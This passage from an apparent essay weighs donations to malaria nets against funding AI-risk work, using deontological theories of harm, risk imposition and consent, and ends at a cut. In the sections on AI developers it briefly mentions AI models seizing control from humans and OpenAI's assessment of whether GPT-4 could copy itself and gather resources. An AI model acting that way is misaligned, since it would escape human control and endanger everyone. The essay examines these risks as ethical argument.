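# AI risk or aid: wrongful risk, duties of rescue and the ranking of causes

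## The choice between aid and AI risk, and the moral distinctions it turns on

Donors who want to do as much good as they can have to choose between causes, which now include aid to people in extreme poverty and work to prevent an AI catastrophe. In an AI catastrophe, advanced AI causes the death of most or all people or a permanent loss of human control.

The usual way to compare aid with work on AI risk is to estimate how many lives each saves and pick the larger number. Many moral philosophers think this leaves something out. On deontological views, what is right also depends on rights, duties and the difference between harming people and failing to help them. These views can support either cause. If AI companies gamble with other people's lives, stopping them might be more urgent than fighting a disease that nobody inflicted. But a donor can save children from malaria quite cheaply, and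 a tiny reduction in everyone's risk can seem a poor reason to let those children die.

### A donor with one million dollars

Suppose a donor has 1 million dollars. She can buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malaria, and save 200 lives at 5,000 dollars each. Or she can fund AI safety research or policy work that cuts the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 80 million. With 8 billion people alive, this saves 8,000,000,000 ÷ 80,000,000 = 100 lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly save nobody. All these figures are assumptions, and later comparisons use the same ones.

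The figure for nets is supported by a good deal of evidence. In August 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, described a 276-million-dollar grant for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and estimated that they would avert roughly 67,000 deaths, at about 4,100 dollars each. Over nineteen years GiveWell has directed more than 1 billion dollars to malaria programmes and expects them to save more than 235,000 lives, at about 4,250 dollars each. The assumed 5,000 dollars is therefore slightly too high, and at the price of the Congo grant the donor would save about 240 people. These figures are still estimates, which GiveWell usually builds from randomised trials and then adjusts. For the Congo it also checked them against a national survey, which showed a fall in infections close to what it had predicted. The next million dollars may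 save fewer lives, however, because Coefficient Giving, the grant's main funder, has raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from 175 million to 1 billion dollars, which may use up the cheapest opportunities.

The figure for AI safety has no comparable evidence behind it. No trial can measure how much a grant changes the chance of extinction, so estimates vary widely with the donor's assumptions. A donor who believes that a billion dollars of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9.9% should expect her million to reduce it by 1 in a million, equivalent to saving 8,000 lives. A donor who suspects that safety research mostly helps companies build powerful AI sooner should use a negative figure. At 1 in 80 million, aid and AI safety are within a factor of two of each other, close enough for moral distinctions to decide between them.

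To rank causes by expected lives saved, a funder multiplies the change in probability by the number of people at stake and funds whichever cause scores highest per dollar. Nets rank above the grant, with 200 expected lives saved to its 100. The grant would match them if it cut the risk by 1 in 40 million.

Counting future people reverses the ranking. If everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards, so the grant also protects everyone who would otherwise be born. If there are F such people, the grant's score becomes (8 billion + F) ÷ 80 million, which passes the nets' score of 200 as soon as F exceeds 8 billion. That is about sixty years of births at the present rate of some 130 million a year. If a trillion people would otherwise be born, the grant scores 12,600.

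This reversal has two weaknesses. It assumes that a child's death from malaria barely changes the size of later generations. If each child saved added her full share of descendants, the nets' score would grow along with the grant's. It also treats the absence of a future person as the same kind of loss as a death, but it is hard to see whose loss that would be, since people who never exist have no complaint. Moral views that start from what an agent owes to particular people therefore cannot simply rely on the trillion figure. To favour AI safety, they need another reason, most obviously that somebody is creating the danger.

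### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe range from a percent or two to well over half, partly because the experts answer different questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for something like human extinction was 5%, or 10% on one of the four wordings, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for one of the 5% wordings, which asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave high estimates. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is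 slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Some individual researchers give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he called this a personal view and said the risk from today's models is low, according to the Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown; both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business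 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that such claims are scientific, since nobody can prove or disprove them, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. These estimates can support the claim that the risk is serious, but they are too imprecise for a donor to work out how much of it her million would remove.

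### Doing harm and allowing harm

An agent does harm when she brings it about, and allows harm when she could prevent it but doesn't. A donor who spends her million on a yacht allows some children to die of malaria. A company whose AI system kills people seems to do harm rather than merely allow it, even if it never meant to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates the question of whether an agent did or allowed harm from four others that people easily confuse with it: whether she intended the harm, whether she could easily have avoided it, whether she made it certain or merely probable, and whether she acted wrongly. The third matters most for AI. Someone who slips small doses of poison into a person's meals, leaving him a 20% chance of survival, still kills him if he dies. So the fact that an AI disaster was unlikely does not show that the developer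 merely allowed it.

James Rachels argued in 1975 that doing harm is not in itself worse than allowing it. He compared two cases that match in every other respect. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones goes to the bathroom planning to drown his young cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Smith kills and Jones lets die, yet Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that when a typical killing is worse than a typical case of letting die, some other factor explains the difference, such as a worse motive.

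Most readers accept the verdict on Smith and Jones, but the step from there to the general conclusion is weaker. Shelly Kagan, himself skeptical of the distinction between killing and letting die, pointed out that the step works only if each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount to the badness of an act, so that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none in any other. But factors might multiply or interact. Other matched pairs also support the distinction. Suppose a driver is rushing to save five drowning people. In one version she passes a sixth person who will die without her help, and in the other the sixth person is trapped on the road and she would have to run him over. In both versions one person dies and five live, yet most people think she may drive past the sixth person but may not run him over.

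Warren Quinn offered a reason for that reaction. If others could destroy a man's body whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over it, and it would in effect belong to the community. Quinn concluded that negative rights (rights that others not interfere) must be stronger than positive rights (rights to assistance). The encyclopedia's author replies that Quinn has shown only that some set of rights must take priority, and has not found anything special about negative rights. She doubts that the distinction matters morally in itself, but concedes that the opposing intuitions are powerful and that she cannot explain all of them away. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, agree with her, but almost all their opponents disagree.

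Even people who accept the distinction struggle to apply it when someone removes a barrier. Jeff McMahan describes a person who leaps from a burning building. A firefighter sets up a free-standing net below, notices that two others have jumped from a window several yards away, and moves the net to catch them. The first jumper dies. The firefighter exerts no force on her, which suggests that he allowed her death, but he also removed what would have saved her. McMahan classes this as letting die, but he calls it killing if a second firefighter moves the net out of malice. Critics object that a person's motive should not settle whether he did something or allowed it.

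Similar cases arise for both of the donor's options. If she has pledged her million to nets and then moves it to AI safety, she looks much like the first firefighter, since she withdraws her own aid to protect others before it has reached anyone. An AI company that switches off one of its own safeguards also removes a barrier it put up. But the danger behind that barrier also comes from the company, which makes the case closer to doing harm than to allowing it.

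### Constraints, permissions and whose reasons they are

If doing harm is worse than allowing it, morality probably contains constraints, which forbid treating someone in certain ways even when doing so would have the best results. The ban on running over the trapped man is one. Morality may also contain permissions to fall short of the best result, for instance by keeping enough money for a decent life when strangers need it more. Duties to aid limit these permissions, but it is hard to say how much those duties demand and whether they determine which cause a donor should choose. If a permission covers the choice of cause, the donor may fund either one.

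Moral reasons can also be agent-neutral or agent-relative. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anybody. If it is bad that a child dies, everyone who can prevent it has some reason to. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, as in a reason not to break *my* promise or neglect *my* daughter. Constraints are normally agent-relative. The constraint against killing requires each person not to kill, rather than to minimize the total number of killings, so it forbids killing one innocent person even to stop two other murderers.

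Even if AI developers violate a constraint by exposing people to risk, the constraint applies to their own conduct, and the donor does not violate it by buying nets. She still has an agent-neutral reason to prevent deaths, but that reason favours nets by 200 deaths prevented to 100. The developers' wrongdoing changes her decision only if outsiders have an extra reason to stop wrongs as such.

### The two arguments

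When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A moral argument for funding AI safety can start from that charge. Call it the argument from wrongful risk:

1. AI developers expose everyone to a substantial chance of death.
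2. It is wrong to expose people to such a chance without their consent or a justification they could accept, even if nobody dies in the end.
3. AI developers have neither the consent nor the justification.
4. Outsiders have much stronger reason to prevent a wrongful harm than a natural harm of the same size.
5. The grant prevents some of this wrong and does not make the donor a party to it.

Therefore the donor should fund AI safety, although nets save more lives in expectation.

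*When it is wrong to put other people at risk* covers the general principle in premise 2, and *Whether AI developers wrongfully gamble with other people's lives* covers premises 1 and 3. The argument relies most heavily on premise 4. On the assumed figures, an expected death from AI must count for more than twice as much as a death from malaria, and for about 2.4 times as much at the price of the Congo grant. *Whether preventing a wrong matters more than preventing a natural harm* considers whether any plausible view goes that far. Premise 5 depends on what the money pays for, so *Complicity of safety researchers and funders in AI development* and *What follows for strategy if AI development is wrongful* both discuss it.

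The opposed argument, the argument from rescue, is about what the donor owes to the people she could help:

1. Children will die of malaria whom the donor can save at small cost to herself.
2. Anyone who can prevent serious harm to others at small cost must do so, as Peter Singer argued from the case of a drowning child.
3. Each child whom the nets protect has a far stronger claim on the donor than any one person has to a cut of 1 in 80 million in the risk of dying.
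4. Weak claims, however many there are, do not add up to outweigh strong ones.
5. The people who create the AI risk should pay to reduce it, so the bill does not fall on the donor.

Therefore the donor should buy nets, even if an AI grant would save more lives in expectation.

*The duty of easy rescue, from a drowning child to a possible catastrophe* covers premises 1 and 2, and also whether a possible catastrophe can trigger the same duty. *When many small claims can outweigh one large claim* covers premise 4, and *Whether AI developers or philanthropists should pay for AI safety* covers premise 5.

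The Congo grant gives a rough estimate of the gap in premise 3. About 46 million of its nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and if those nets account for all 67,000 averted deaths, about one death is averted for every 690 nets. With two people under each net, a sleeper's chance of dying falls by about 1 in 1,400, which is more than 50,000 times the reduction that the AI grant gives each person alive. Still, 1 in 1,400 is a long way from certain rescue, and nobody can say beforehand which children will live because of the nets. *What contractualism says about malaria nets and extinction risk* discusses whether a child's claim depends on her chances beforehand or on the death she actually escapes. *Weighing deontological views when unsure which morality is right* covers how a donor who finds the premises on both sides plausible can act on that doubt.

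## When it is wrong to put other people at risk

A constraint against killing clearly applies to the driver who runs over the trapped man, because she knows he will die, but it gives no direct guidance about an act with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, attributes this gap to the examples philosophers choose, nearly all of which involve harm that has already happened or is certain to happen.

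A workable constraint on imposing risk has to permit lighting a gas stove, which might explode and kill the neighbour, and forbid playing Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger's head. A constraint that covered every risk would forbid lighting the stove, and driving too. One that covered only certain death would permit the roulette and hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. Philosophers disagree about what separates the two cases.

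### Rights against risk

Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's right before the risk itself counts as a violation. He saw no principled place to draw the line. He proposed that a community may forbid an activity that is too dangerous to others, but must compensate the people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as an epileptic who may not drive. This settles what a community owes after a ban, but not which risks it should ban. If it instead permits a risk on condition that the risk-taker pays for any damage, the payment cannot compensate someone who dies.

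Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people have a claim against others not to be harmed, but she doubted that they have a further claim not to be put at risk of harm. In one of her cases a man comes home, flips his hall switch as he does every evening, and by a freak coincidence sends a burst of electricity into the house next door, which burns his neighbour. Thomson thought that he had infringed a claim of the neighbour's, though nobody could have predicted the accident and he was not to blame. The roulette player is a problem for this view. If the chamber is empty, he harms nobody and so infringes no claim against harm, yet most people think he has wronged the sleeper.

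David McCarthy defended the right not to be put at risk, which Thomson doubted, and so his view gives the correct verdict on the sleeper. But it also implies that every motorist infringes the rights of every pedestrian she passes. He can accept this, because a person with a good enough reason may sometimes infringe a right. The right then no longer distinguishes the stove case from the roulette case, since both infringe it, and the difference must lie in whatever makes an infringement permissible.

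Unruh argues that the reasoning behind the constraint also limits it. She builds on Fiona Woollard, who extends Quinn's point about owning one's body by arguing that endless demands on a person would also put her body at everyone's disposal. A ban on all risky conduct would make such demands, since anyone's body and belongings can hurt someone, however careful the owner. Unruh concludes that a person may impose a risk if it is small enough and if giving up that type of activity would seriously restrict her life. She may cook on gas, but she may not drop stones from her balcony onto the pavement for fun. Much depends on what counts as a type of activity, because skipping one car trip is a tiny loss but never driving is a large one. Unruh uses the narrowest description under which the activity still carries the same type of risk and would still be a real loss to give up, so using the stove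 counts as one type whichever burner the cook lights.

### Thresholds, discounts and the skier

The simplest rule is to ignore any chance of killing below some probability *t*. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) gives a counterexample. Someone is about to press a button that will benefit her modestly and has a chance just below *t* of killing one person. Then she learns that the button has the same chance of killing a million people instead. Surely she should reconsider, but the rule gives her no reason to.

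Whether a risk exceeds the threshold also depends on how the agent lists the possibilities. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) finds this weakness in every rule for ignoring improbable outcomes. Suppose *t* is 1 in 10,000 and a lorry driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone today, which is over the limit. If he instead lists the twenty streets on his route separately, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a death, every risk on the list is below the limit.

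Absolutists, who think that nobody may ever kill an innocent person whatever is at stake, seem to need a probability threshold more than anyone, since otherwise the faintest chance of killing an innocent person would trigger the ban. Jackson and Smith (2006) argued against absolutism in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with the example of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Only shooting him will save them. Nobody knows whether he means to kill them, which would make shooting him legitimate defence, or has no idea what he is doing, which would make it the killing of an innocent man.

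Suppose the absolutist permits the shot as long as the chance that the skier is innocent is at most 5%. If a second skier threatens ten other people, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, the absolutist may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%, so it seems that he may not shoot both, even though shooting both consists only of two shots that he is permitted to take.

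*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, replies that many deontologists think what an agent may do to one person does not depend on what she may do to somebody else. Each skier can complain only about his own 4%, not the combined 7.84%, so the absolutist may shoot both. This removes the contradiction, but it also lets the absolutist shoot a hundred such skiers, although he is then about 98% likely to kill at least one innocent person. That seems hard to reconcile with refusing to kill one innocent person to save ten.

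Moderate deontologists can replace the threshold with a discount, giving a constraint less weight as the harm becomes less likely. MacAskill and Mogensen adopt a version of this from Seth Lazar. The agent scores each possible outcome by how strongly her moral reasons favour it, with killings scored well below deaths she merely allows, and averages the scores weighted by probability. Suppose killing a person counts ten times as heavily as failing to save one. Then nobody may run over one man to save five, because 10 is more than 5. But an ambulance driver may take a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing a pedestrian if it improves her patient's chance of survival by more than 10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100. The button causes no difficulty either, since a million possible deaths weigh a million times as much as one.

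The absolutist cannot accept this, because on the same figures it permits killing one person to save eleven. A more general worry is that the calculation includes the gains from a risk but takes no account of whether they go to the person who bears it.

### Fair systems and justification to each person

Sven Ove Hansson thinks that everyone has a right not to bear risks that others create. Someone who creates a risk may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition because most of the pedestrians whom motorists endanger also ride in cars or buses and eat food that came by lorry. A factory that poisons the air of a village does not meet it if the villagers neither work there nor buy its goods.

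Hansson's view has difficulty with people who stand outside the exchange. Someone who lives off the land beside a motorway gets the fumes and almost none of the benefits, but it is not obvious that everyone else must stop driving until he benefits too. A case from Frances Kamm, which MacAskill and Mogensen use for another purpose, creates the opposite difficulty. A community considers buying an ambulance with automatic controls that prevent it from braking for a pedestrian whenever running him over would save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be the patient or the pedestrian, so the scheme is fair and improves everybody's chances. Most people still think it would be wrong for the community to buy the ambulance.

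Contractualists start from the idea that acts must be justifiable to each person. In T. M. Scanlon's version, as Suikkanen describes it in *Contractualism*, an act is right if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one considers how each person's life would go if people generally followed it, finds the strongest objection that any single person could raise, and compares it with the strongest objection to each alternative. Nobody may add other people's burdens to her own. In the case of driving, the pedestrian objects to a small chance of death, and the would-be driver to a life without cars. Scanlon thought it permissible to build a bridge, even though a worker may die, if the builders take reasonable precautions. Philosophers disagree about whether the worker's objection is to his small chance of death beforehand or to the death that somebody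 will suffer. *When many small claims can outweigh one large claim* discusses this disagreement.

Other contractualists have tried to say what the person at risk can demand. James Lenman's answer is, roughly, that the agent must be able to tell her truthfully that he tried throughout to avoid harming anyone and took the precautions this aim requires. But a man who keeps a tiger for fun behind the best available fence could say the same, and his neighbours would still object. Rahul Kumar appeals to the regard that people owe one another. On his view, someone who treats another person's safety as if it did not count wrongs her, even if she comes to no harm. This explains the roulette case well. It does less well with a motorist who despises pedestrians but drives impeccably, since her attitude does not make her driving wrong.

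### Consent

A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1 in 100 chance of death has accepted the risk, and a competent surgeon does not wrong her if she dies. Actual consent is the clearest justification for putting someone at risk. But it cannot be required in every case, because no motorist can ask everyone she will pass, and a single refusal would stop her from driving. Consent can also be a weak justification. Suikkanen reports Scanlon's point that some people are modest enough to accept bad treatment, which does not make the treatment right.

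Hypothetical consent avoids the veto because it requires only that the person would have agreed if asked and thinking clearly. But this standard would also permit John Harris's survival lottery, in which a society kills people chosen at random and uses each one's organs to save several patients. The lottery raises everyone's chance of survival, so everyone has reason to agree to it, yet few people would call the killings permissible on that ground.

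Collective consent, such as a vote, avoids the veto without relying on a hypothetical agreement. It works best when the voters bear the risk themselves. If a town votes for a chemical plant and the waste flows to a village downstream, neither the villagers nor people born later have consented. A majority can also vote to put the plant next to a minority. So something like Hansson's condition of fairness is needed as well as a vote.

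### Whether a risk that comes to nothing wrongs anyone

Most risks never result in harm. If people are wronged only when they are harmed, most reckless drivers wrong nobody, and the rest wrong only the people they hit.

John Oberdiek thinks that putting people at risk narrows their freedom by closing off safe options, even when no harm follows. He compares it to hiding a trap on a path in the woods, which stops walkers from using the path safely even if none of them ever steps in it. The account suits dangers that people have to live among, but it is harder to apply to the sleeping stranger, who had no plans for those three seconds. Still, if she learned about the roulette the next morning, she could resent the man, and not merely disapprove of him as an outsider might. That is some evidence that he wronged her in particular, although she may be resenting his contempt for her more than the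 probability of harm.

Unruh, following Barbara Fried, separates whether an agent may do something, which depends on the chances when she acts, from whether she must compensate somebody, which depends on what happens afterwards. If two people speed down the same road and one hits a child, both had the same reason to slow down, but only one has a victim to compensate. On this view, a risk that was wrong to take is still wrong if no harm results. Premise 2 of the argument from wrongful risk requires no more than this, because it concerns only whether people may impose the risk.

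### The paralysis argument

Discounting by probability seems the most workable of these rules, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that combining it with ordinary constraints leads to disaster. They intend this as a reductio ad absurdum.

A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child exists. A driver who goes out to buy milk slightly delays many strangers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, so every such trip risks changing who is born. If she changes even one conception, she is causally responsible for a new person and for everything he does, including whom he delays in turn. Some of the people who exist as a result will cause fatal crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and others will prevent deaths that would have. MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that, over the centuries, the deaths caused and the deaths prevented may each reach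 the thousands or even the millions.

The moral steps are as follows:

1. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm.
2. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to confer an equal benefit. Without this, constraints would not forbid running over one person to save five, since the driver who does so also does good.
3. A benefit that an agent merely allows counts for about as much as one that she brings about. If she can use a vial of medicine to save one person, or leave it for somebody else who will save five with it, she should leave it.
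4. The driver has no reason to expect more unforeseeable deaths if she goes out than if she stays in. But she does the ones that follow from going out, and merely allows the ones that follow from sitting still.

Suppose the trip causes *D* deaths and prevents *D* deaths, a death that the driver causes weighs *w* times as much as one she allows, and the foreseeable good of the trip is *b*, measured in lives. The trip scores *b* + *D* − *wD*. If she stays at home, *D* people still die and *D* people still escape death, but she only allows this, so she scores *D* − *D* = 0. She may go only if *b* exceeds (*w* − 1)*D*. If *w* is 2 and *D* is 1,000, the trip would have to foreseeably save more than 1,000 lives. Buying milk would not justify the trip, and neither would rescuing a child on the way, so she should do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

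MacAskill and Mogensen support the verdict by imagining a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. Rolling them earns the player one dollar, but it also saves a life if the result is below average and kills someone otherwise. Most people would refuse to roll, and MacAskill and Mogensen say that driving to the shop is much the same gamble. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, similarly questions whether an AI system that must never harm anyone could do anything at all.

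### Replies to the paralysis argument

Several replies are meant to show that the remote deaths do not count. Lenman, writing about consequentialism in 2000, held that agents should ordinarily disregard effects that nobody could foresee. But the driver can foresee that people will die, even though she doesn't know who or when. Unruh compares her with someone who tips an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous. That person plainly has a reason to stop, even though he cannot identify any of the victims.

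Others point out that the deaths depend on other people's free choices, or on a very complicated causal chain. But the harm an arms dealer does by selling to a murderous dictator also depends on someone else's choices, and he should refuse the sale even if a competitor will make it. For complicated causal chains, MacAskill and Mogensen describe a stage magician's box with a button on top and millions of unknown mechanisms inside. Pressing the button kills the person in the middle of the front row, and whoever presses it has done harm, however obscure the mechanism.

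David O'Brien suggested restricting constraints to harms that the agent intends or uses as a means, as the doctrine of double effect does. His suggestion appears in the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology* (2021), which also explains a problem with it. The restriction would allow the milk buyer to make her trip, because she intends no deaths. But it would also allow a driver to run over one person on her way to save five, because she does not intend his death either, and most deontologists want to forbid that.

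*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that having a child sets off the same chain of unforeseeable harms and benefits as driving to the shop. Few deontologists think having children is wrong, so they probably give harms less extra weight than the argument needs. They could also reply that the benefits of creating people far exceed the harms, but this helps less than it appears to. If benefits that people allow count as much as benefits they confer, the same good arrives when the driver stays at home, so it drops out of the comparison. The deaths prevented cancel, however many there are, which leaves the driver with (*w* − 1)*D* to outweigh.

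The essay's better suggestion uses the example of Eric, who is on his way to rob a bank when another motorist cuts him off. He robs it a few minutes late, and the robbery goes differently. The motorist affected which robbery took place, but she did not harm the bank's customers. Similarly, the stranger whom the milk buyer delays was going to have a child anyway, and that child would also have had a life with both harms and benefits. But it cannot be enough that the harm would have happened anyway, because that is also true of the arms dealer's sale.

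Unruh develops the most complete reply. She argues that the constraint has little force against an act that raises nobody's chance of suffering harm. The milk run is exactly as likely to prevent the early death of someone who will be alive in 200 years as to cause it, so given what the driver knows, it leaves that person's prospects unchanged. Similarly, a woman might find a rock balanced on the rail of a motorway bridge and swap it for an identical one that is equally likely to fall. Her rock may kill a motorist, but the swap puts no motorist in more danger, whereas putting a rock on an empty rail would.

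The automatic ambulance appears to be a counterexample to this, because it improves everybody's chances and still seems wrong. Unruh answers that the constraint covers harm in any respect, not only harm on balance. The ambulance raises each person's risk of being run over and lowers their risk of dying from lack of treatment, and the second change does not cancel the first. The milk run, as far as anyone can tell, raises no risk in any respect.

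Unruh also has to answer the objection that people should care about becoming killers, whatever the odds. She imagines an officer in charge of a mass vaccination who can use either of two stores of vaccine, each with the same share of contaminated vials. Switching to the more convenient store makes different people ill but changes nobody's odds, and it seems permissible. But the campaign already benefits everyone, which may be part of why the switch seems so. Her reply also fits badly with an earlier chapter, where she says that an agent has a reason against conduct that makes the agent more likely to harm a given person. A trip to buy milk does that, compared with sitting still. To escape paralysis, Unruh has to give the victim's chances of being harmed priority over the agent's chances of causing harm. That seems right, since the person in 200 years has no reason to care whose trip to the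 shop it was.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to avoid paralysis. They propose that an agent may act if she aims to make the very long-term future better, because that good is large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harms. Everything she does would then have to serve that aim, which is extraordinarily demanding. The forum essay argues that even this may not work, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long and terrible one more likely, and the constraint weighs harms more heavily than benefits. If Unruh is right, deontologists can avoid both paralysis and this demand by applying their constraints only to acts that put somebody in more danger than before.

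### A checklist for wrongful risk

No single test gives the right answer in all these cases, but most of the theories look at the same features of a risk. None of them gives a way to weigh one feature against another. Driving is permissible without anyone's explicit consent because it does well on the other features. Playing Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger does badly on all of them. *Whether AI developers wrongfully gamble with other people's lives* applies these features to AI companies.

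1. Size. What matters is the probability together with the severity of the harm and the number of people exposed, as the button that might kill a million shows. The baseline is the risk that people would face if the agent did nothing.
2. Benefit to the people at risk. A gain to someone else does not repay them, and a gain of another kind may not either. Unruh's example is a company whose product makes one cancer more likely and another less likely by the same amount. Its customers come out even, but the company has still exposed them to the first cancer.
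3. Precaution. Someone who takes a permissible risk must still reduce it where she reasonably can, with safety equipment for the builders of a bridge, for example, and a fund for those who get hurt.
4. Alternatives. A risk is harder to justify if the agent could get the same benefit more safely, or could give up the activity at little cost to her own life.
5. Consent. Free and informed agreement by the person exposed can make even a large risk permissible. Without it, a fair vote among the people who bear the risk counts for something, and the claim that they would have agreed counts for less.

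## Whether AI developers wrongfully gamble with other people's lives

Premise 1 of the argument from wrongful risk is that AI developers expose everyone to a substantial chance of death, and premise 3 is that they do so without consent or an acceptable justification. The mathematician Olle Häggström defends both in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). Most replies to the charge dispute one item on the checklist for wrongful risk.

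### The taxi driver at the bridge

Häggström imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the impatient driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release a new model, GPT-5. Altman hoped to give millions of people a useful product, but in Häggström's view he also accepted some chance that the model would seize control from humans and perhaps kill them all.

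The two cases differ in three ways, and Häggström thinks each difference makes the release harder to justify than the jump. The passenger knows the odds of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The release endangers eight billion people rather than four. Finally, the driver asked his passengers, but Altman asked almost nobody. The second difference is less clear than he suggests, because a product that helps millions is worth far more than five minutes. The third seems the most important, since it would remain even if the odds were known and the benefits large.

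OpenAI released GPT-5 and it did not take over the world, but that outcome doesn't vindicate the decision. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but recommended further work on the question in their report. The test went ahead anyway. In 2023, OpenAI similarly concluded in its report on GPT-4 that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. The company called for further research but released the model.

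### How much risk is too much

With eight billion people alive, a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström calls this an awful lot of corpses for one product. He doesn't rest his case on the figure, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. He also leaves out future generations. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> future people would raise the 8,000 to 10 billion, but he considers this a detour when the people alive today could be dead by 2030. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, supports him on this point despite being skeptical that AI will kill everyone. Whatever philosophers think about future people, nearly all of them agree that extinction would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will.

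The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%. He argues that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below half at the 35th release, when it is 49.3%. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. This assumes the risks are independent, which they probably aren't. If ten models prove harmless, the eleventh is probably safer than people feared, unless it is much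 more capable than the others.

AI developers cannot use Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reply about the skiers, that each person can complain only about the risk to himself. Every release endangers the same eight billion people, so each of them can complain about the total risk he faces from all releases.

The people who run the leading AI companies can hardly defend AI development as a whole by saying that the risk is small. According to Torres, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023. They could more plausibly say that the next release carries little risk, and for most models so far they may have been right. But each release also pays for a more capable successor, and a company that intends to build the successor can't treat the current model's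 risk as all the risk it imposes.

Other developers may sincerely think that even the total risk is negligible. If their evidence supports this, they do nothing wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, so people are wrong to dismiss the danger merely because nobody can describe a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Before modern medicine, for example, nobody could conceive of a virus, yet biological warfare has since become a real danger. Sincerity is a poor safeguard when several companies can each go ahead alone, because the one with the most optimistic estimate will decide for everyone. Häggström therefore thinks that developers should have to show in advance that the risk is small, and this seems right when the people who bear the risk have no way to check.

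Nicholas Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that deontologists who oppose AI development are hypocrites. People might run somebody over when they drive to work, or give strangers the flu by talking to them, so he concludes that merely risking other people's deaths cannot be wrong. He thinks critics who reply that the AI risk is larger are arguing about numbers, which makes them consequentialists.

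Decker's first point is correct, and every theory of risk discussed earlier accepts it. But a deontologist can care how large a risk is and still ask who bears it, who gains from it and whether anyone agreed to it. Driving does well on those questions, better than AI development does. It also does better on Unruh's test of whether giving up an activity would be a serious restriction. An AI company could give up the risky activity, building systems that could overpower people, and still sell translation software or tools for designing drugs.

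### Whether the people at risk stand to gain

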